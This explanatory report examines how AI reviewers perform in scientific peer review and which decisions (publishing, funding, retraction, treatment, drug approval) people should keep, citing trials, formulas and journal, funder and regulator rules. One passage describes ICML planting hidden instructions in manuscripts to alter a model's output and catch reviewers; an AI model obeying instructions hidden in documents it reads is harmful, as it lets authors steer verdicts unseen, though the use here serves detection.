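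| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, an editor with no training in statistics may make decisions less accurate by overruling a model that checks trial reports for standard faults. A specialist should make them more accurate when they depend on knowing a field's normal practice, which is where AI reviewers are weakest.

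Results vary widely around these averages, and some point the other way. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. In the newer analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 effects include a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents did the search and extracted the data for that analysis, and the team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Using the better of two measured averages as the baseline also overstates it slightly when the two are close. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone.

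Dividing the work between a person and a model may be more effective than having the person approve the model's complete verdict. The 2026 analysis found an association between handling different sub-tasks and better joint performance, but presents this as a hypothesis for experiments to test. For the walking study, a model could recompute the percentages while the editor finds out how the patients joined.

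### Two trials in live peer review

In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML tested how rules affect reviewers' use of language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two policies. One banned language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a randomly chosen tenth to the ban.

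| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, rated reviews written under the permissive policy slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved the difference. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. People who oversee reviews seem to reward length to some extent, which is a weakness when a model can produce any amount of text.

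The ICML trial measured the effect of assigning a policy, and many reviewers broke theirs. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. Papers under the permissive policy could also go to reviewers under the ban. The permissive policy prohibited the uses most likely to change a verdict.

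The organisers also randomised 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either policy. On the 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). If using a model shifts every reviewer's score by the same amount, that shift can be roughly estimated by dividing the score difference by the gap between the groups' rates of model use. In the survey, 91.5% of all permissive-policy reviewers used a model, a gap of 69 percentage points, which would rule out an upward shift of more than about 0.1 points. But a detector of AI-generated text classified 65% of the permissive group's reviews and 52% of the other group's as at least partly AI-written. With that gap of 13 points, an upward shift of half a point would still fit the data. The true gap is uncertain because the detector misclassifies some reviews and cannot show when a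 reviewer used a model only to understand the paper.

Even a precise result of zero would not show that reviewers catch a model's errors, because bad advice could lead some reviewers to score too high and others too low without changing the average. Of the reviewers who used a model, 84% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, but the trial did not test whether they had. In an earlier experiment, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews did not correlate with the quality of those reviews.

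In an earlier trial at ICLR 2025, a model instead commented on reviews that people had written. Several instances of Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*). Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. Thakkar and colleagues, who ran the trial on more than 20,000 reviews, found that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which version they were reading considered the revised reviews more informative.

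This arrangement protects the reviewer's independence, because the model comments only after the person has formed a view. But the 27% does not show whether reviewers accepted the good suggestions and rejected the bad ones. Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 of the reviewers and found that the more experienced ones were less likely to revise. They may have been better at rejecting useless suggestions, or less willing to change their text. Those who described their changes had mostly added explanations or clarified the wording, and one reported "some language changes, but not my decisions".

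### Judging first

A journal can keep an overseer's judgment independent by asking for their verdict before showing them the model's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports strong support for keeping judgments separate. Researchers combined diagnoses from people and models for more than 2,100 written cases, and the mixed groups were more accurate than people or models alone because people and models make different mistakes.

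Combining two separate verdicts is different from letting a person revise theirs after reading the model's. The medical students had also ranked the diagnoses before they used AI, and 26 of them still did worse afterwards. Recording a first verdict therefore doesn't prevent the model from making a person's judgement worse, but it does make the change visible. An editor-in-chief could ask what evidence led an editor to change a verdict to be closer to the model's, and could do so for every such case. However, someone still has to assess the paper in full, so the model saves little time.

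Another option is to show the model's advice with a warning about how far to trust it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average accuracy rating from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

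The trial cannot show which part of the warning helped. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Other models can recognise an inserted error, but the light stays green if all the models make the same error on their own.

### Random audits

To find out how good a model's ratings are overall, a journal can have people re-rate a random sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how large the sample has to be. In the simplest version, the model rates every paper and people rate some of them. If the model's average rating is 7.0 and people rate the sampled papers 0.8 points lower on average than the model did, the corrected average is 6.2. Because the sample is random, this correction works even if the model's ratings are poor, but poor ratings make a larger sample necessary. Kim's formula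 can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings, n:

1/n = (1/n\* − 1/N) / (1 − R²) + 1/N

Here N is the number of papers the model rates, and n\* is the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a model. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Suppose a journal wants the precision of 200 human ratings and has a model rate 2,000 papers. If R² is 0.7, the journal needs 65 human ratings. If R² is 0.3, it needs 145, and if R² is zero, it needs all 200, however many papers the model rates.

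Human ratings are most useful where the model predicts them badly. In one of Kim's examples, a model rates 500 items of each of two kinds, and its ratings predict human ratings with an R² of 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. The cheapest design uses 33 human ratings for the first kind and 61 for the second. Such differences are common. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 depending on which aspect of the communication they were rating.

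The method treats human ratings as correct and needs a pilot study to estimate R². It estimates an average and leaves most individual verdicts unchecked. If 1% of the model's verdicts were disastrously wrong, a random sample of 65 would contain none of them about half the time.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A journal can combine a random audit with selective judgment, which sends people the verdicts the model is least confident about. Suppose a model judges 1,000 papers and makes 100 errors, 60 of them among 200 uncertain verdicts and 40 among 800 confident ones. People can check only 200 of the verdicts.

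| Verdicts that people check | Errors among them | What the journal learns about the confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 uncertain ones | 60 | Nothing |
| 200 chosen at random from all 1,000 | About 20 | Roughly how often they are wrong |
| 150 uncertain and 50 random confident ones | About 47 | A less precise estimate |

The mixed design seems the best use of the 200 checks. It catches about 13 fewer errors, but it gives some warning if the model's confident verdicts are worse than expected. All these figures assume that people recognise a wrong verdict when they check it. If automation bias makes them miss half of the wrong verdicts they check, the journal will catch half as many errors and will also underestimate the model's error rate. People should therefore judge at least the audited cases before they see the model's verdict.

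### Counting how often people overrule the model

Counting how often people overrule a model is easy, because the software can record it. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal review when people overrule a model in more than, for example, 15% of cases. The paper also recommends locking the model's version and regularly running it on a fixed set of cases with known answers, called sentinel cases, with an alert if performance moves more than 5% from its starting level. Nobody has yet validated these thresholds.

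MedJUDGE sets stricter requirements for uses with higher stakes. It places literature summaries in the lowest of three tiers because their errors affect only research, and tools that directly inform patient care in the highest. Judging studies is harder to place, since a wrong risk-of-bias rating can affect a treatment guideline and eventually patients.

Studies of AI judges in health care have so far included little checking by human experts. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. About three quarters of the studies used a GPT model as a judge, which is a problem when the model being judged belongs to the same family. The two can agree because neither detects an error, which Li and colleagues call shared ignorance.

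A count of overrulings can also mislead. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases, attentive editors will overrule it about 10% of the time. Editors who have stopped reading will almost never overrule it, and an alarm set at 15% would flag neither group. A very low rate should therefore also prompt a check of the editors. With the editors' general consent, a journal could mix AI reviews with known errors into their ordinary work and count how many they catch before any decision goes out.

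## Which scientific decisions should people keep, and what do the rules require?

Finding an error in a paper is a task whose result someone else can check. In a consequential decision, such as whether to publish or retract a paper, fund research, recommend a treatment or approve a drug, someone acts on a scientific judgment in a way that affects people or the scientific record. A model could point out that the patients in the walking study chose their own group, but the journal would still have to decide whether to reject the paper or publish it with a more modest conclusion.

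Scientific institutions separated advice from the authority to decide long before language models existed. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). According to ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, an editor does not have to follow reviewers' recommendations and is ultimately responsible for everything the journal publishes.

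The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) divides the work in a similar way, according to its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). At least three experts write critiques of each grant application, and their panel scores the applications it discusses. Staff then weigh the scores against the institute's priorities and propose a funding plan, and the institute's leaders make the awards.

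A model could therefore supply some of the advice without changing who decides, but an editor who follows every AI recommendation has in effect handed over the decision. Advice can also change research before anyone acts on it. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even tools meant only to inform human reviewers would encourage authors to do work that passes the tools' checks rather than develop better theory or run exploratory studies.

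### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that accepting a scientific claim requires a value judgment in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It has four premises:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
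4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. In one of his examples, people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

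Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should only say how probable a hypothesis is, and that the people who act on it should decide what probability they need. One finding can inform many decisions, so no single level of evidence suits them all. A laboratory might start a new experiment on a claim that is 60% likely to be true, while a doctor might want a much higher probability before prescribing a drug.

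Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas objected to Jeffrey's division of labour for a different reason. Scientists have to make uncertain choices before they can calculate any probability. In one of Douglas's cases, pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Experts who later examined the same slides counted different numbers of tumours. Classifying a borderline slide as cancerous could lead to unnecessary regulation, and classifying it as harmless could leave people exposed. Scientists have to make that choice even if they report only a probability at the end.

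AI reviewers face similar borderline cases. For example, if a trial report gives no information on whether researchers concealed the random sequence, a model has to rate the omission as a mild or serious concern.

A model also has a threshold for acceptance, even if nobody chose it. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language technology conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them, and GPT-5 and o3 accepted about two thirds, although the conference had accepted less than 25%. Verma suggests that values learned from human feedback, such as tolerance and benevolence, shape how models review. The test can't confirm this, because the researchers didn't vary the training or give the models a target acceptance rate. But a journal that relied on these models without setting its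 own standard would have applied a very lenient one.

### Calculating the threshold

We can state the fourth premise exactly. Suppose a claim has probability p of being true, wrongly accepting it causes a loss of A, and wrongly rejecting it causes a loss of R. Correct decisions cause no loss.

Expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × A

Expected cost of rejecting = p × R

Accepting is better when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which gives:

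accept when p > A / (A + R)

If wrong acceptance is nine times as costly as wrong rejection, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. These invented costs show how much it can vary:

| Decision | Cost of wrong acceptance | Cost of wrong rejection | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a finding to retest | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Offer patients a cheap, safe walking group | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Recommend a drug with serious side effects | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
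| Approve a drug when a safe alternative exists | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |

If other evidence makes it 60% likely that walking prevents second heart attacks, the hospital can reasonably offer the walking group even though the walking study is invalid. The journal should still refuse to publish the claim as written, because it has to judge whether this study justifies its conclusion.

The formula works only if the probability is well calibrated. Suppose wrongly accepting a claim has a loss of 9 and wrongly rejecting it has a loss of 1, so the threshold for accepting is 0.9. If an overconfident model gives the claim a probability of 0.95 when 0.8 would be right, someone using the formula will accept it. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, more than double the 0.8 from rejecting it.

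Instead of accepting or rejecting a claim immediately, people can often pay for more evidence. Suppose an expert check costs 0.3 on the same scale and always gives the right answer. The check is worth paying for when the probability lies between 0.3 and about 0.97. Below that range, it is better to reject the claim without a check, and above it, to accept. When mistakes do much more harm than checks cost, a model should therefore send most uncertain cases to people.

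The argument from inductive risk implies that someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be, but not that a person has to judge every case. A funder could weigh the two kinds of mistake once and let a well-calibrated model apply the resulting threshold to thousands of claims. This would be hard to do well when the harm from a mistake varies from case to case, as it does for drugs, and current models' probabilities are often unreliable. Both objections are practical, though, and better models could weaken the second.

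### Responsibility, appeals and shared mistakes

Accountability is another reason to keep people in charge. An editor can explain a decision to an inquiry and lose their job over it, and a model can do neither in any meaningful sense. But accountability requires only that someone answer for the decision. An editor-in-chief could be accountable for a system that makes thousands of decisions, as they already are for their staff's work.

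Naming a responsible person also does little good if that person lacks the time, evidence or power to catch and correct mistakes. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control. Kim and colleagues, who ran the ICML trial, note in their review of earlier research that using AI may shift accountability from people to the system and lead to worse work.

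A second reason for keeping decisions with people is the right to contest them, which requires an explanation of the decision and someone able to change it. In July 2026 the company QED Science published a ranking of what it considered the best 1% of the past year's preprints, based on an AI score for originality and validity. Spichak (2026) reports in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* that the researcher Sina Booeshaghi criticised the company for not releasing the code, which its cofounder Oded Rechavi said was proprietary.

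QED Science also asked experts about 100 preprints whose scores disagreed with where they were eventually published. The experts were confident about 70 and sided with the score on more than 64% of those, or about 45. This is some evidence for the score on average, but an author who thinks the tool misread their methods still needs to see the objection and put their case to someone else.

Human review often fails this test too, since a referee may give a low score with hardly any explanation. A model can easily give detailed reasons. The right to contest a decision is therefore a stronger argument for an independent appeal than for having a person decide first. The appeal should go to a person or at least a different system, because the same model would probably repeat its mistake.

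The third reason is that a mistake in a widely used model would affect every journal that uses the model. Suppose each of three journals has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound paper. If their errors are independent, all three reject it only 0.8% of the time. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each journal, all three reject it 20% of the time.

But a shared model is better at keeping out invalid papers. Suppose each journal also has a 20% chance of accepting an invalid paper. An author who tries three independent journals has a 49% chance of getting it published, but only a 20% chance if all three use the same model. The danger of a shared model is therefore greatest for sound but unusual work, which may need several chances to find a receptive editor. Dolan also reports a worry that relying heavily on AI could make scientific thinking more uniform.

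Authors could also learn what a shared model misses. If rewriting a paper raises its score everywhere the model is used, the model loses much of its advantage in keeping out bad papers. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because their errors overlap.

### When a human veto makes things worse

The strongest reply to these arguments is that people are slow and make mistakes. King and Worthington list well-known failings of human review, including missed errors, low agreement between reviewers and resistance to unorthodox findings. Their AI reviews beat those of paid experts in most comparisons. If a model judges better than an editor, letting the editor overrule it could do harm.

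Suppose a model approves 1,000 papers and 50 of the approvals are wrong. An editor blocks 60% of the wrong approvals but also 4% of the right ones.

| | Model alone | Editor can block approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 50 | 20 |
| Sound papers blocked | 0 | 38 |
| Total errors | 50 | 58 |
| Total cost if errors cost the same | 50 | 58 |
| Total cost if a wrong approval costs 9 times as much | 450 | 218 |

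The veto increases the number of errors but more than halves their total harm when wrong approvals are much worse than wrong rejections. The case for a veto is therefore stronger for drug approvals than for routine conference papers.

A better model changes the result again. If only 5 of the 1,000 approvals are wrong, the same editor removes 3 errors and blocks about 40 sound papers. Even if a wrong approval counts as nine times as harmful as a blocked sound paper, the total harm rises from 45 to about 58. A veto that is worthwhile today could therefore become harmful as models improve, unless the editor also gets better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. These error rates are invented, and few if any journals know their own.

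NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for a single meeting round in January 2027. To handle this workload, most panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of about half, and summaries will no longer describe the discussion. All applications will still get three written critiques. Applicants therefore often get less than a full panel debate, and a fair comparison with AI should use the review they actually get.

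The reply depends on models being better than people at the particular judgment. Current models seem to beat typical referees at finding standard faults in trial reports, but they often miss a single specialised flaw. The evidence supports reducing human control over checks for standard faults much sooner than over a final verdict.

### The choices that King and Worthington discuss

King and Worthington think AI review could improve speed and quality and reduce hostility between authors and reviewers, but they also see worrying downsides. Turner describes one of their options, in which a journal publishes an official prompt for AI review and authors revise their paper against it as often as they like. They then submit the final AI review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. The editor reads both alongside a second AI review, generated with a private prompt, calls in human reviewers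 for hard cases, and makes the final decision.

Authors who get an AI review before submitting can answer objections before anyone rejects their work, which could also save months. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, tried an AI review on a paper he already had under consideration at a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and two more studies, and Bloom wished he had run the review before submitting.

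Authors could also use the public prompt to revise a paper until the model's review listed no more problems, even if the evidence had not improved. The private prompt offers some protection, but two reviews from similar models can miss the same problem. If neither review mentioned how the patients joined the walking group, the authors' letter would not discuss it, and the editor might not recognize the paper as a hard case. Sending a random sample of apparently easy papers to human reviewers would show how often this happens.

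UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* summarises a proposal under which journals would limit AI to tasks they can validate, audit its reviews, give authors a right to respond, and leave the final judgment to people. Journals would first run pilots to measure decision accuracy and the treatment of novel or risky work. The pilots matter most, because King and Worthington did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI review.

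### Rules for journals and funders

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE holds people ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helps to produce, and asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which tool they used and why. Under *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's AI policy or get permission before using AI, and should check that the content is valid. Under *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, editors should not upload manuscripts to systems that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree.

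These rules establish who is responsible but include little about how that person should check an AI review. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, made a first attempt at general recommendations in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in decision making* (2021). According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now is the time for AI in peer review* (2026), COPE still had not given reviewers clear, practical guidance by June 2026.

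Journal policies differ even within a field. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compares two finance journals. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, bars referees from uploading any part of a manuscript to AI tools and allows AI only for improving language or searching the literature. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) finds that medical journals prohibit AI more often than AI conferences do, mainly because of confidentiality.

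PREreview, a site where people review preprints, says that "all reviews should be authored by people", even though it has no unpublished manuscripts to protect. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that some users had posted apparently AI-written reviews without saying so, while others had declared their AI use but published many reviews very quickly. The site wants readers to know when reviewers use AI, but it does not want to punish reviewers who admit it.

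Funders have been stricter. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* bans reviewers from using AI to analyse or critique applications, and requires them to sign an agreement to comply. The stated reason is that nobody can guarantee where AI tools send or store the data. NIH (2026) restated the ban in May and limits each principal investigator to six applications a year, partly because a growing number are written with AI. The UK's national funding agency, UKRI, told its assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments. The US National Science Foundation told reviewers in 2023 not to upload proposals to tools it had not approved.

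Confidentiality is a good reason to keep grant applications out of a public chatbot. It would not rule out a model running on the funder's own computers, and it has no bearing on whether the model's judgment is sound. A funder would need another reason to keep AI out of grant decisions on a secure system.

### Conferences, preprint servers and mathematics

ICML's permissive policy let reviewers give a paper to a language model only if the tool did not train on the data and kept it for a limited time. The policy forbade "delegation of judgement and critique", which includes asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Kim and colleagues report that authors insisted on the conference's other policy, a complete ban, for 29% of main-track papers. Many reviewers broke the policy that applied to them.

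The permissive policy prohibits using a model to look for errors, one of the uses with the best evidence behind it. But it allows a model to explain the paper before the reviewer has formed a view, which could influence their judgment just as much. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* instead recommends that reviewers make their own assessment before reading AI feedback.

ICML enforced its rules by hiding instructions in manuscripts that would affect a model's output. It identified several hundred reviews whose writers had broken a policy by giving the paper to a model, and it rejected submissions by reviewers it found in violation. Hidden instructions provide much stronger evidence than software that classifies text as human-written or AI-written. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written when a model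 had only polished the language.

ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose AI use and take responsibility for the output. In its statement on the 2026 conference, ICLR says it uses AI detectors only to choose which papers and reviews need a closer look. It acts on a suspect paper only if a person supervising the reviews finds concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who post very poor AI-written reviews can have their own papers rejected.

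The preprint server arXiv bans authors for one year if they clearly did not check a model's output, and afterwards takes their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv announced the rule (FlowingData, 2026). Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, describes the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). Examples are references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Moderators must verify the evidence, and authors can appeal before the ban becomes final (TechSpot).

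This standard is sensible for punishing carelessness because anyone can easily check the evidence. It doesn't test validity, since a careful author can remove every trace of AI from a worthless paper. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) warn that the rule may be impossible to police at scale.

In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and calls the limit a stopgap. arXiv still received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A cap gives moderators more time per paper only if it reduces total submissions,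 and it applies equally to sound and unsound papers.

Mathematicians have set out principles for AI use in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and more than 2,600 people have signed. It makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their published results. Under the declaration, reviewers who use AI should say how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendations. The declaration also suggests that mathematical organisations could require human explanations of the central arguments in AI-generated proofs, and formal verification where appropriate.

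The declaration is not binding. Its request for human explanations goes beyond correctness, because one of the values it aims to protect is understanding why a theorem is true. A proof that passes Lean may be correct without giving mathematicians that understanding.

### Treatments, drugs and the EU AI Act

In 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support systematic reviews published a joint position on AI that supports RAISE, a set of recommendations for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis. The position permits the use of AI for judgments such as risk-of-bias ratings, but review authors remain responsible for their work, including the decision to use AI, and must show that it does not compromise the review's methods or integrity. They should also report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgments, which would include a rating that a model proposes and a person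 then approves.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the risk based on how much the model contributes compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. The guidance gives the example of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, where a model decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. The risk is high because the model alone makes the choice and a mistake could kill someone, so the company would need strong evidence that the model works.

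More evidence is required when an error would do more harm, which is close to inductive risk in practice. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, including human-centred design, a clear context of use and checks in proportion to risk.

Neither document gives a model the power to approve a drug. FDA staff have had an internal language model, Elsa, since June 2025 to help them read and summarise documents, but the agency makes the decision. In the European Union, an EMA expert committee gives an advisory opinion and the European Commission grants the authorisation.

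Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Being aware of automation bias may not protect overseers much on its own, since the doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a model gave them flawed suggestions. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

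Most AI peer review probably falls outside Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include reviewing papers. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. But a university that used a model to score job applicants' papers could fall under Article 14, because the high-risk list includes AI for evaluating job candidates and making promotion decisions. Software that helps doctors choose a treatment may also be high-risk, if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification.

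### Which form of authority suits which decision?

The rules rely on six forms of human authority, and each has a different weakness.

| Form | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Keep confidential work out of AI tools | Hard to enforce |
| Disclosure | Show where people used AI | Does not show whether the output is right |
| Sign-off | Make a named person responsible | The person may approve without checking |
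| Veto | Stop a wrong approval | Can also block sound work |
| Audit | Measure how often the system is wrong | Leaves most individual verdicts unchecked |
| Appeal | Correct a wrong rejection or accusation | Nobody appeals a wrong approval |

A veto lets people stop mistaken approvals and an appeal lets them reverse mistaken rejections, so knowing which mistake does more harm can help people decide which safeguard matters more. Sign-off alone has the weakest support for any decision where errors are serious, but it is all that many rules require.

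**Screening papers for errors** needs the least human authority. A model can send possible errors directly to the authors, who can correct them or explain why the model is wrong. The journal should audit a random sample of papers, including some the model didn't flag. If it also rejects papers because of these checks, authors must be able to appeal to a person.

**Publishing** should remain an editor's decision for now, because AI verdicts vary greatly between models and the editor must also judge a paper's importance and suitability. The editor should record their own view before reading the AI review. For a trial that could change medical treatment, at least one qualified person should have the power and time to block publication. For a conference paper with modest consequences, auditing decisions and allowing appeals may do more good per hour of human work than having someone check every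 approval with the power to veto it.

There is less evidence on how well AI can assess **funding** proposals, because most tests of AI reviewers use finished papers, and a proposal has no results to check. With the applicants' permission, NIH could compare a secure model with its panels on old applications before letting the model influence awards. Until someone runs such a test, there is little basis for giving a model more than an advisory role, and no basis for assuming it would do worse than an overloaded panel.

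A retraction publicly damages a paper's authors, and even an accurate model can make many false accusations if few of the papers it screens are invalid. The procedures at ICLR and arXiv offer a good pattern. Software can flag a paper, but a person should confirm specific evidence, and the authors should be able to reply before the decision and appeal afterwards. A long delay can also leave doctors relying on a false result, so a journal could publish a notice of concern while it investigates.

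When reviewers **recommend a treatment**, a model can serve as an extra appraiser, but its ratings on RoB 2, a risk-of-bias tool, still match those of trained people too inconsistently for it to replace both human appraisers. The people should rate the trial separately from the model, then look for the evidence behind any difference. The team should also state how it weighed recommending a useless treatment against missing a useful one, so that patients and doctors with other priorities can decide for themselves.

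**Approving a drug** justifies the most human control, because a wrong approval can harm many people before anyone notices. A formal veto is of little use unless officials can examine the trial data themselves. Wrong refusals also lead to deaths when a disease has no other treatment, and the patients who would have benefited may never find out. Regulators therefore need to audit refusals as well as approvals, and they should set the approval threshold for each disease before they see a model's recommendation.
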